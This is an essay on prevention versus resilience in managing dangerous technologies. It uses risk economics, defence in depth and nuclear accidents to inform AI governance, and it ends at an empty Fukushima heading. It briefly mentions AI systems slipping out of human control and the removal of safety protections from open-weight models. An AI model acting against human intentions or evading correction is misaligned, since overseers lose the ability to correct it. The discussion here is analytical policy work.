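# Prevention and resilience in managing dangerous technologies: lessons from nuclear, biological and financial risk for AI governance

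## What is the difference between prevention and resilience?

Prevention lowers the chance of a disaster, and resilience lowers the damage if one happens. Engineers, emergency planners, health officials and financial regulators all use some version of this distinction, often under other names. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), some people want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, while others expect them to spread and want society to be ready. Both strategies draw on the same limited money and attention, and both have been tried in older fields such as nuclear power and banking.

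In a disaster, a cause produces an event, the event does damage, the damage spreads for a while, and then people repair what they can. In an office building, for example, wiring rules are prevention because they make it less likely that a worn cable starts a fire. Sprinklers, fire doors and insurance are all resilience. Sprinklers hold down a fire that has already started, and fire doors confine it to one part of the building. Sprinklers belong to the response, the part of resilience that works while the damage is still spreading. Insurance helps only after the fire is out. It does not undo the physical loss, but it spreads the cost of rebuilding over many policyholders, so the owner can rebuild instead of going bankrupt.

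The expected loss from a fire is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million fire costs $10,000 a year on average, and halving either the probability or the damage halves that loss. The calculation does not show which is cheaper to halve.

In 1981, a failed switch in the mechanical room of the State Office Building in Binghamton, New York, caused an electrical arc and a fire, which released toxic coolant from a transformer and sent poisonous soot through the building and into the streets. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviews a book on the accident by the sociologist Lee Clarke and notes that state fire codes required builders to seal ventilation shafts near a mechanical room, but New York State had exempted itself. Seals would have kept the poison in one room, even though they would not have stopped the fire.

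Most resilience has to be in place beforehand, so it is not the same as waiting to see what happens. It can also fail for mundane reasons. Lodge (2009), in *The Public Management of Risk*, recalls that hospitals lost power in the London blackout of August 2003 because nobody had stored diesel for their emergency generators. In the English floods of July 2007, flood barriers were widely available, but some never arrived because the water had cut the access roads. Engineers use the term defence in depth for stacking several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Its characteristic weakness is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several layers at once, as the flooding of the roads did.

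### Which event counts

Whether a measure counts as prevention or resilience depends on the hazard event, meaning the event taken as the reference point. Prevention lowers the probability of that event, and resilience lowers the damage it causes. Lodge, for example, puts flood defences under "anticipation" and dealing with the aftermath under "resilience". That works if the hazard event is water in the streets, but if it is the heavy rain upstream, flood defences could equally count as resilience because they limit the damage from the rain. Emergency managers do not always separate the two. The four-phase model of crisis management, as *The Rise of Resilience* (2019) presents it, begins with a single phase called mitigation/prevention.

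The ambiguity matters more with AI because the chain of events leading to harm is long. Suppose a developer releases a model that can help people work with dangerous microbes. Somebody tries to misuse it, acquires a pathogen and causes an outbreak, which grows into a pandemic. DNA screening comes between the attempt and the acquisition, and flags dangerous genetic sequences before a supplier produces them to order. A health official who worries about outbreaks will call screening prevention, while someone who starts from the model's release will call it resilience, because it limits what happens after the release.

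Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, take the second view. They sort resilience measures by whether they help society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock, and they define the resisting kind as measures that "reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs". DNA screening appears there, and so does multi-factor authentication against break-ins to computer accounts. Yet their glossary defines resilience as the ability to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks, with no mention of resisting them. On the glossary's definition DNA screening would not be resilience at all. Some of their measures against biological attack change label as the hazard event moves along the chain, as does the more drastic step of not releasing the model:

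| Measure | Hazard event: the model's release | Hazard event: an outbreak | Hazard event: a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention |
| DNA screening | Resilience | Prevention | Prevention |
| Contact tracing and quarantine | Resilience | Resilience | Prevention |
| Stockpiled medicines, used once a pandemic is under way | Resilience | Resilience | Resilience |

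Two people can therefore agree on every row and still disagree about whether society should rely on prevention or resilience. Their disagreement is real only if it remains after both have named the event they want to prevent. For biological harm, the natural choice is an outbreak, because that is when people begin to fall ill, and DNA screening then counts as prevention. Withholding the model is nonproliferation, which means keeping more actors from getting a dangerous capability.

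### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The best-known argument for leaning towards resilience comes from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. An early version is a letter he wrote in April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) responded to the charge that the industry had made too little effort to remove risk. He argued that a society that permits no trial without a guarantee against error cannot do anything new, and so cannot learn. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He defined resilience as "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur", and contrasted it with anticipation, the attempt to foresee harms and stop them.

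He wanted a balance between prevention and resilience, since leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. For energy policy, he recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous failures and using several energy sources, so that others can take over when one fails. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry.

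Nine years later, Wildavsky built this into a theory in *Searching for Safety*. He argued that the same things bring both safety and danger. A new drug injures some patients and cures others, so a ban also forgoes the cures, and nobody can identify the people the drug would have saved. He therefore thought the test of a policy should be its net benefit rather than the absence of harm. In his view, nobody can work out that balance in advance, so people have to find it through many decentralised trials, noticing and correcting the failures. He also held that a whole system stays stable only if its parts are free to take risks and sometimes fail, which he called the "rule of sacrifice".

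According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience where people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. Where they have only the foresight or only the remedy, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a misjudged precaution uses up resources and may itself do harm. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that effective anticipation requires knowing the nature and probability of the harm and having remedies that work. Wiring rules easily meet these requirements. Resilience requires less foresight, but it needs a large store of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and organisations, that people can apply to unexpected problems.

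By resilience, Wildavsky means a general capacity to cope with the unforeseen, which is a narrower notion than limiting damage. A sprinkler limits damage, but people install it against a danger they have foreseen, so in his scheme it relies a good deal on anticipation. Evidence that rich and flexible societies cope well therefore supports wealth and flexibility, and only indirectly supports a particular stockpile or emergency plan. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who had written an earlier book with Wildavsky, further softened the opposition between anticipation and resilience. In a passage that Short quotes, she counts anticipatory institutions among the things that make a population resilient.

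Wildavsky's broadest evidence is that society has grown safer while new hazards kept arriving, from which he inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short does not accept this inference. Many of the "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered through study and closer monitoring. Public health monitoring, which contributed to falling mortality, might also not have happened under governments as passive as Wildavsky preferred. If so, the long improvement in safety came partly from prevention, and we cannot tell from the trend alone how much trial and error contributed.

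The other main objection concerns how benefits and harms are distributed. Wildavsky added them up across society and, as Short notes, said openly that he gave little weight to who received them. But the firm that runs a trial collects the profit if it succeeds, while its neighbours or workers may suffer if it fails. In Binghamton, the state had exempted itself from the fire code, and the people who breathed the soot had no say in that decision.

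Compensation might close the gap. Wildavsky admired the older law of personal injury, which waited for harm to occur and then fitted the remedy to it. He complained that strict liability, under which a firm pays even if it was not negligent, had turned the courts into another branch of regulation. Short replies that the older law treated victims callously, and that the law of his own day neither deterred companies from practices whose injuries appear late nor paid victims in proportion to their harm. These failures are unfair, and they also weaken trial and error, which improves things only if whoever can correct an error also feels it or at least hears of it. Trial and error also requires that somebody is still able to learn from the error, which would not be the case after an irrecoverable loss, meaning damage after which a society can no longer rebuild or correct its mistake.

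### Two senses of resilience

The essay *Carrying the Fire* traces part of Wildavsky's case to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations living in harsh and variable conditions absorb extremes better than those in mild and steady ones. Holling's later paper, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), distinguishes two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is the ability to resist disturbance and return quickly to the old state. Ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. For a ball lying in a valley, engineering resilience is how quickly it rolls back after a push, and ecological resilience is how far it can be pushed before it crosses the ridge into the next valley.

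Prevention can increase while resilience falls. Wild herds on the grasslands of east and south Africa grazed in short, intense bursts, which held back productive but drought-sensitive grasses and let deep-rooted, drought-resistant species grow. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. Output rose in the short term, but the drought-resistant grasses declined, and a drought that the land would once have survived could now turn it into shrubland more or less permanently. Holling describes something similar in the forests of eastern Canada, where insecticide used against the spruce budworm in the 1950s and 1960s protected the pulp industry and encouraged it to expand, but left large areas of forest vulnerable to a worse outbreak than any before.

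On this evidence, successful prevention can erode resilience, because a system protected from small disturbances loses whatever allowed it to survive a large one. The evidence comes from ecosystems managed for steady output, however, and applies to human institutions only by analogy. Holling also gives a counterexample in birds and mammals, which keep their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. They tolerate an internal range of only about 20 degrees centigrade, compared with about 40 for cold-blooded land animals. They flourish even though they have lost resilience to changes in body temperature, the very thing they regulate.

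Planners measure the two properties differently. They can measure the first by how many weeks a flooded town takes to reopen, and the second by how large a flood would make its people leave for good. A town can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Wildavsky's test for anticipation was whether people know enough. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that with new technologies this knowledge comes late. He wrote that early on, when control is possible, too little is known about the harmful consequences to justify control, and by the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution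 was obvious, whole economies depended on cars.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and the remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from his work mostly aim to limit the harm from mistakes. They include choosing technologies whose course people can still correct, keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and designing things to tolerate error. Wildavsky recommended something similar for energy, although he wanted less regulation and Collingridge wanted more public control over technology.

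The dilemma is also weaker than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests it against some forty years of experience with pollution, aviation and nuclear power, and concludes that industrial democracies have controlled many such risks well. A new technology can pose familiar dangers, as when a novel factory process gives off substances whose effects chemists can work out. Regulators are usually late but tend to catch up. The article counts this as success only if the natural environment can tolerate the damage in the meantime without suddenly collapsing. It also identifies the kinds of risk that remain hard to manage, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities".

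General-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, fits that description well. Bengio and colleagues describe a problem much like Collingridge's, in which policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. Evidence is scarcest for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because new abilities tend to appear in them first.

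How long a technology can be controlled depends partly on how it is released. The parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers set during training, are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Bengio and colleagues point out that such a release is irreversible and that bad actors can remove the safety protections. The developer's control ends on the day of publication, whereas with the car it faded over decades.

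An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, often with little human oversight. Its errors can therefore become actions before anyone has reviewed them. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues define it as having no clear path to regaining control, which, taken literally, excludes recovery.

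## How should effort be divided between the two?

Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance each year of a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. Its expected loss, the probability times the damage, is $10 billion a year. A programme that halves the probability saves $5 billion a year, and so does one that halves the damage. Whichever programme the country adds second saves only $2.5 billion a year, because the first has already halved the expected loss. If each costs $3 billion a year, the country should buy only one, although either would be worth buying on its own.

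### Ehrlich and Becker's model

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker worked out a more general version in 1972, in which people can vary how much they spend on each. They called spending that lowers p "self-protection" and spending that lowers L "self-insurance", to distinguish both from insurance bought from a company. Self-protection is prevention, and self-insurance is resilience. Economists do not always distinguish the everyday words. Courbage, Rey and Treich (2013) use "prevention" for both in *Prevention and precaution*, and point out that some measures lower both p and L. Good brakes, for example, make car crashes both less likely and less severe.

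Let x be the amount spent on self-protection and y the amount spent on self-insurance. Both have diminishing returns, so each further dollar lowers p or L by less than the dollar before. A risk-neutral person, meaning someone who cares only about the average outcome, wants to make the expected loss plus the spending as small as possible:

p(x) · L(y) + x + y

If the best mix includes some of each, it satisfies two conditions:

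−p′(x) · L(y) = 1  and  −p(x) · L′(y) = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in probability from one more dollar of self-protection, and L′(y) is the change in damage from one more dollar of self-insurance. In words, the person should keep spending on each until the last dollar lowers the expected loss by one dollar.

In the example, suppose the first extra $1 billion a year of prevention would lower the probability from 2 to 1.7 per cent. That saves $1.5 billion in expected damage, so it is worth doing. If the next billion lowers the probability to 1.5 per cent, it only breaks even, and the country should stop there. But if the country had already halved the damage to $250 billion, the first step would have saved only $0.75 billion and would not have been worth taking. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) accordingly describes self-protection and self-insurance as substitutes, meaning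 that people who use more of one should want less of the other.

The two conditions together imply that −p′/p equals −L′/L, so the last dollar spent on prevention should lower the probability by the same percentage as the last dollar spent on resilience lowers the damage.

Governments often give the two jobs to separate agencies, which can upset this balance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the model to whole countries, which usually cannot buy insurance. Its example is an island that floods every other year without dikes, every six years with 6-foot dikes, and every eleven years with 15-foot dikes. The islanders can also store food in dry years for use in a flood year. The lower dikes give them five dry years to save for each flood and the higher dikes give them ten, which halves what they have to store each year. Dikes therefore make stockpiling easier, and an agency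 that ignores this benefit will build them too low.

In the extreme case, the agency in charge of food stores enough to make a flood year as comfortable as a dry one. The dike builders then see no benefit in preventing floods and build nothing, even though the islanders still pay for the stores that cover each flood. Ihori and McGuire call this a self-inflicted form of moral hazard, a term that normally means taking more risk because someone or something else will bear part of the damage. They conclude that governments tend to focus too much on insurance and too little on making war or catastrophe less likely. Their argument is theoretical, and dike building stops completely only if its planners completely ignore what the stores cost. A milder form of the problem seems likely wherever prevention and insurance have separate budgets.

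### Does caution favour prevention?

Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average outcome in return for less uncertainty. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance, but not always on self-protection.

In *The economics of self-protection*, Peter (2024) gives the example of a person who has 200 and faces a 65 per cent chance of losing 100. Paying 30 would lower that chance to 35 per cent. The last row of the table adds, for comparison, a self-insurance measure that also costs 30 and has the same average result.

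| Choice | Wealth if the loss happens | Wealth if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 (65% chance) | 200 (35% chance) | 135 |
| Pay 30 to lower the chance of loss | 70 (35% chance) | 170 (65% chance) | 135 |
| Pay 30 to lower the loss from 100 to 54 | 116 (65% chance) | 170 (35% chance) | 135 |

A risk-neutral person has no preference among the three options. Self-protection makes the bad outcome rarer but also worse, because the 30 is spent whether or not the loss happens. It also does not reduce the variance, the standard measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average. Someone who particularly dislikes the worst outcomes will therefore choose not to spend the 30 on it. Self-insurance takes money from the good outcome and adds it to the bad one, and every risk-averse person prefers that to doing nothing.

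The example depends on a very high chance of loss. For rare disasters, caution usually does favour prevention. Courbage and colleagues review a series of results in which greater risk aversion raises self-protection when the probability of loss is below some threshold and lowers it when the probability is above. The threshold is exactly one half for one simple form of preferences, but in general it varies with the person. Suppose the chance of losing 100 is 2 per cent, and paying 1 lowers it to 1 per cent. Paying makes the worst outcome worse by only 1, while it cuts the variance by about half.

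Risk aversion favours resilience even more. A 1 per cent chance of losing $500 billion and a 2 per cent chance of losing $250 billion have the same expected loss, but a risk-averse country prefers the second. The equal-percentage condition therefore no longer holds. As Ehrlich and Yin explain, the last dollar spent on self-protection must lower the probability of damage by a larger percentage than the last dollar spent on self-insurance lowers the damage itself, because self-insurance does more to reduce the spread of outcomes.

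That advantage assumes that the resilience measure works. If the measure in the table's last row fails, its buyer ends up with 70, which is worse than having bought nothing. Courbage and colleagues report that when a measure can fail in this way, people who are more risk-averse do not necessarily buy more self-insurance. They also note that self-insurance is only really tested during the loss. The London hospitals that had emergency generators but no diesel discovered the problem during a blackout.

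The timing of the payment also affects how much prevention people choose. In Peter's example, the payment and the possible loss fall in the same period, so the payment makes the bad outcome worse. Governments, however, usually pay for prevention years before any loss would occur. Courbage and colleagues describe a two-period model by Mario Menegatti in which people pay first and face the risk later. When the chance of loss is one half, people who save more when facing uncertainty choose more self-protection than risk-neutral people do in this model, but less in the one-period model.

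Peter also reports a result by the economists Sweeney and Beard that, for any two people, each would spend more than the other on some self-protection measure. This limits what anyone can infer from actual spending. A country that spends a lot on prevention may have good preventive measures available, and need not be more cautious than its neighbours.

### Three layers and the halving rule

Multiplying p by L requires a figure for the damage, and for human extinction it is hard to say what that figure would be. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, avoid the problem by looking only at the probability of that one outcome. They divide the path to extinction into three stages, with a layer of defence at each. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe strikes at all, response makes it less likely that the catastrophe becomes global,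 and resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Their "resilience" is thus only the last part of resilience in the wider sense, which also includes the response. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c · g · e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery.

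If, to use invented numbers, c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent, the probability of extinction is their product, 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three factors halves that probability. Percentage points are a poor guide to where effort should go, because taking five points off c halves the risk while taking five off g removes only a quarter of it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor we can halve the most times with the resources available.

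A factor close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. Their example is a large asteroid. Astronomers can look for asteroids and perhaps deflect them, which lowers c, and governments can secure food production, which lowers e. But if a large asteroid hits, the damage is global almost at once. Since g is close to 1 and likely to stay there, they advise spending nothing on reducing g and strengthening prevention and resilience instead. By the same reasoning, if a risk would almost always cause irrecoverable loss once it became global, the money should go to the earlier layers.

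Epidemics are different because they start small and grow in many steps, which leaves more chances to intervene. When growth is exponential, an early response can achieve far more than a late one. Nuclear war lies in between. It can grow from a few people's decisions to a global disaster in very few steps, so there are few chances to stop it. But blocking even one step would achieve a great deal.

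How widely to spread the money depends on the size of the budget. Suppose the first halving of c costs $1 billion, of g $2 billion and of e $4 billion, and each further halving of a factor costs twice as much as the one before. A government with $1 billion should spend all of it on prevention. With $17 billion it can afford three halvings of c, two of g and one of e, which together reduce the risk to one sixty-fourth of its original level. Spending it all on prevention would pay for only four halvings and reduce the risk to one sixteenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total budget is relatively large.

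The argument for spreading money across layers assumes that each halving of c costs more than the last, which is a stronger assumption than ordinary diminishing returns. If every halving cost $1 billion, each billion would still remove fewer percentage points than the one before. But the government should never spend on another layer, because it could always buy the next halving of c at the same low price. Rising costs are plausible, because people tend to take the cheap measures first, but somebody would have to check this for each risk.

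People can use the rule without knowing the level of c, g or e, but they need to estimate the proportion by which a measure would lower one of them, and for e there is hardly any experience to go on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they do not say how to divide money between different risks, and that they leave out interactions between the layers. For instance, traffic restrictions are part of the response to a pandemic, but they might slow research on a treatment that would stop the disease from being fatal.

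Another objection is that early layers are used more often than late ones, so they may deserve more effort than the rule gives them. The table applies the invented numbers above to 1,000 separate cases of the same risk.

| | Catastrophes | Global catastrophes | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further measures | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| c halved | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| g halved | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| e halved | 100 | 20 | 0.5 |

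All three measures do equally well against extinction, but halving c also avoids 50 catastrophes, most of which would have stayed local. Whether this changes the allocation depends on how much worse extinction is than lesser catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from the view that it is far worse, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On that view, the last column outweighs the other two and the rule barely changes. A government that is also responsible for ordinary floods and epidemics has good reason to put more into prevention, and then into response, than the rule suggests.

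### Layers that fail together

Layers of defence look very effective when their failures are independent. Two layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would then fail together only 1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both. That cause occurs 2 per cent of the time. The remaining failures, 8 per cent for each layer, coincide by chance about 0.64 per cent of the time. The layers now fail together about 2.6 per cent of the time, although each is as reliable as before.

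Adding layers helps little when they share a cause of failure. A third layer of the same quality, exposed to the same power cut, lowers the joint failure rate only from 2.6 to about 2.05 per cent, whereas three independent layers would all fail 0.1 per cent of the time. Reducing the risk of a power cut is more effective. Halving that risk lowers the joint failure rate of two layers from 2.6 to 1.6 per cent, while halving one layer's separate failures lowers it only to 2.3 per cent. The same arithmetic applies when engineers check a reactor design against a numerical safety target.

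The formula c · g · e still holds under common-cause failure, because g and e are conditional probabilities. In the extinction model, g is the chance that the response fails once prevention has failed. The mistake is to estimate g from how well the response works on an ordinary day. In the two-layer example, the second layer fails 10 per cent of the time overall but about 26 per cent of the time when the first has failed, so a planner who uses the 10 per cent figure will think the country much safer than it is.

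Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give examples of how one event can weaken a defence against another, though they do not calculate the effect of shared causes. They advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the airport became too congested to keep taxiing planes on a separate route from those taking off, a measure that would have prevented the collision.

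### General and specific measures

The calculations so far cover one hazard at a time, which can undervalue measures that work against many. Suppose a country faces five unrelated disasters like the one at the beginning, each with a 2 per cent yearly probability and $500 billion of damage. Its expected loss is $50 billion a year. Halving the probability of one of them saves $5 billion a year. General preparedness, such as food stocks and practised emergency services, saves just as much if it lowers the damage from all five by only 10 per cent. If there is also a sixth disaster of the same size that nobody has thought of, general preparedness saves another $1 billion a year, while prevention aimed at the known five does not reduce the loss from the sixth.

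This puts Wildavsky's case for general resources in numerical form, and the case is strong where hazards are numerous and poorly understood. But it supports general measures, and not all of these are forms of resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that restricting access to dangerous information may prevent many kinds of malicious attack, whatever the target. Better international cooperation could strengthen several layers of defence at once. Some forms of resilience are also highly specific, such as a stockpiled vaccine against one virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether the next dollar does more against a specific risk, a cluster of related risks, or underlying conditions, such as regional wars, that weaken many defences.

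General measures also have diminishing returns. A self-sufficient shelter could protect its occupants from both a pandemic and a failed harvest. But the researcher Nick Beckstead, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite, has argued that new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

Relying on one general reserve creates its own common-cause problem, because two disasters close together draw on the same food and the same exhausted emergency workers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. In the example of the five disasters, general preparedness is worth its full $5 billion a year only if the country has time to refill its stores between disasters.

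## What did nuclear power learn from its accidents?

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after its operators shut it down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and may melt, which engineers call core damage. Radioactive material can then escape. If core damage is the hazard event, prevention means keeping the fuel cool, and resilience means keeping the radioactive material away from people.

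### Five levels of defence

*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an expert group for the International Atomic Energy Agency and usually called INSAG-10, is the standard account of how to combine prevention and resilience. It describes five levels of defence, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Wide safety margins, tested materials, trained staff |
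| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | A relief valve that opens when pressure gets too high |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling after a coolant pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Using any available fresh water to cool the reactor |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, restrictions on food |

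Levels 1 to 3 are mainly prevention, Level 5 is resilience, and Level 4 is a mix of the two. At Level 4, restoring cooling in time prevents core damage, while protecting the containment, the strong and nearly leak-tight structure around the reactor, limits what escapes if the core is damaged. The IAEA points out that for emergency services outside the plant, nearly everything at Level 4 is preventive.

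The IAEA gives prevention priority because a damaged plant behaves less predictably than an intact one, so engineers can be less sure that later measures will work. But the IAEA considers it inconsistent to drop off-site emergency plans just because the earlier levels of protection look strong, and it does not accept accident plans as an excuse for poor design.

Having several layers also makes safety claims easier to check. If the aim is one failure in a million, nobody could test a single layer that reliable, because it would almost never fail. Three independent layers that each fail once in a hundred times give the same result, and engineers can observe failure rates of that size. But fifteen years before Fukushima, the IAEA warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

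### Targets for core damage and releases

Regulators use two main numbers. Core damage frequency is the average number of core damage accidents per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. Large early release frequency counts only accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before evacuation or sheltering can protect people nearby. It therefore depends partly on the emergency services, because fewer releases count as early if they can clear the area faster.

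Under safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and a similar limit applies to cancer (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*). These risks are hard to calculate, so the NRC instead uses benchmarks of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release in 100,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the core damage benchmark would allow about one accident a century.

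For new designs, the NRC also wanted fewer than one large release in a million reactor-years, whether early or late. A designer who could show that core damage was rarer than that would meet this goal without any containment. On behalf of the NRC's staff, Taylor (1990), in *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues*, proposed a further goal that would still require containment. It should fail in no more than about one in ten core damage accidents, however rare those accidents are, a principle he described as "not putting all the eggs in one basket". His reason was that estimates for very rare accidents are unreliable, because analysts have little data on common-cause failures, find human error hard to quantify, and cannot be sure that they have thought of everything.

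The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, objected that such a goal could distort the balance of a design and discourage better protection of the core. For example, suppose a design would suffer 100 core damage accidents in ten million reactor-years, and containment would fail in ten of them. If a design change prevented 80 of the 90 accidents that containment would have survived, 20 accidents would remain, and containment would still fail in ten of them. The new design would be safer but would miss the goal by a wide margin.

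Five months later the commissioners approved the one-in-ten figure in the NRC's *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues* (1990), but only as a basis for guidance. They added that it should not discourage accident prevention, and they allowed alternatives. Taylor had suggested, as one alternative, requiring containment to stay within set stress limits for 24 hours after core damage begins, so that much of the airborne radioactivity decays before anyone needs to vent the building.

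The goal applied to new designs, and some existing reactors fell far short of it. The Mark I is a small containment used at 23 of the 104 American reactors operating in 2012 and at most of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. For five American plants with a Mark I, the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Evaluation*, written after Fukushima, puts the chance of containment failure after core damage at between 66 and 98 per cent. In practice, these plants relied on preventing core damage. The NRC had already found in the 1980s that one Mark I plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, was fairly unlikely to have a core melt, but that a large melt could severely challenge its containment.

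### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open and let coolant escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument gave a misleading reading, which made them think the system had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

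The valve, a Level 2 device, failed. Level 3 worked until the operators overrode it. They eventually restored the cooling, and the containment held. Siu and colleagues estimate that the accident released about one two-millionth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl. Level 5 was slow, however. The first advice to leave, for pregnant women and small children living nearby, came 54 hours into the accident, although core damage had begun after two hours. If the containment had failed early, the advice would have come too late.

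The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, meaning that small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next so fast that there is little time to step in. Perrow thought that a system with both properties was bound to have serious accidents eventually, and he called them normal in that sense.

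Perrow argued that adding safety devices might not help, because each device makes the system more complex. Better management has limits too, because complexity requires operators who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation cannot easily have both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but could keep and improve less dangerous systems such as chemical plants.

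Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow. They studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents, including air traffic control, aircraft carriers and a nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff there looked constantly for small failures, reported their own mistakes and trained for emergencies. The researchers also found a way around Perrow's dilemma. On a carrier, the crew follows the formal hierarchy for routine work, but when the pace picks up, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank.

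Three Mile Island gives the Berkeley group some support. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The industry had therefore already seen this combination of failures. The IAEA counts learning from operating experience among the accident's main lessons.

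One weakness in the evidence for high reliability is that the researchers chose organisations because of their good records. Reactor crews also cannot practise on a real meltdown the way carrier crews practise landings thousands of times. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of the American nuclear arsenal and found more support for Perrow's. But that theory is hard to test because it gives no accident rate, so an accident that is bound to happen eventually might still be 10,000 years away.

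Complexity and coupling can also change. After Three Mile Island, plants adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms, which tell operators how to respond to a sign such as a rising temperature without first working out its cause. This makes a confusing accident less dangerous. Studies of severe accidents also showed that hours often pass between the first failure and unavoidable core damage. According to the IAEA, plants developed Level 4 accident management to use this time.

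### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test at low power, with the emergency cooling switched off and too few control rods in the core. In this type of reactor, power rose when cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had a flaw that made them briefly increase power in part of the core as they went in. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, power surged and destroyed the reactor within seconds.

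Level 1 had failed in both design and operation. Level 2 could not keep the reactor stable, and the shutdown system, part of Level 3, made things worse. The reactor had no full containment, so the release began at once, and crews at Level 4 could only try to smother a fire that burned for about ten days. Thirty workers and firefighters died in the explosion or within the next few months.

Level 5 also worked badly. Residents of Pripyat, the nearest town, did not leave until the following afternoon, and the Soviet authorities were slow to stop people from drinking contaminated milk. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, though most survived it. Poland, which lay in the path of the fallout, gave protective iodine to more than ten million children within days. Food controls and iodine do not require evacuation, and at Chernobyl they could have prevented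 much of the harm to health after the explosion.

The IAEA also concluded that defence in depth needs an effective regulator and a safety culture. Physically separate barriers can still fail for the same reason if the same institution designs them badly, runs them carelessly and hides the problems.

### Fukushima and common-cause failure

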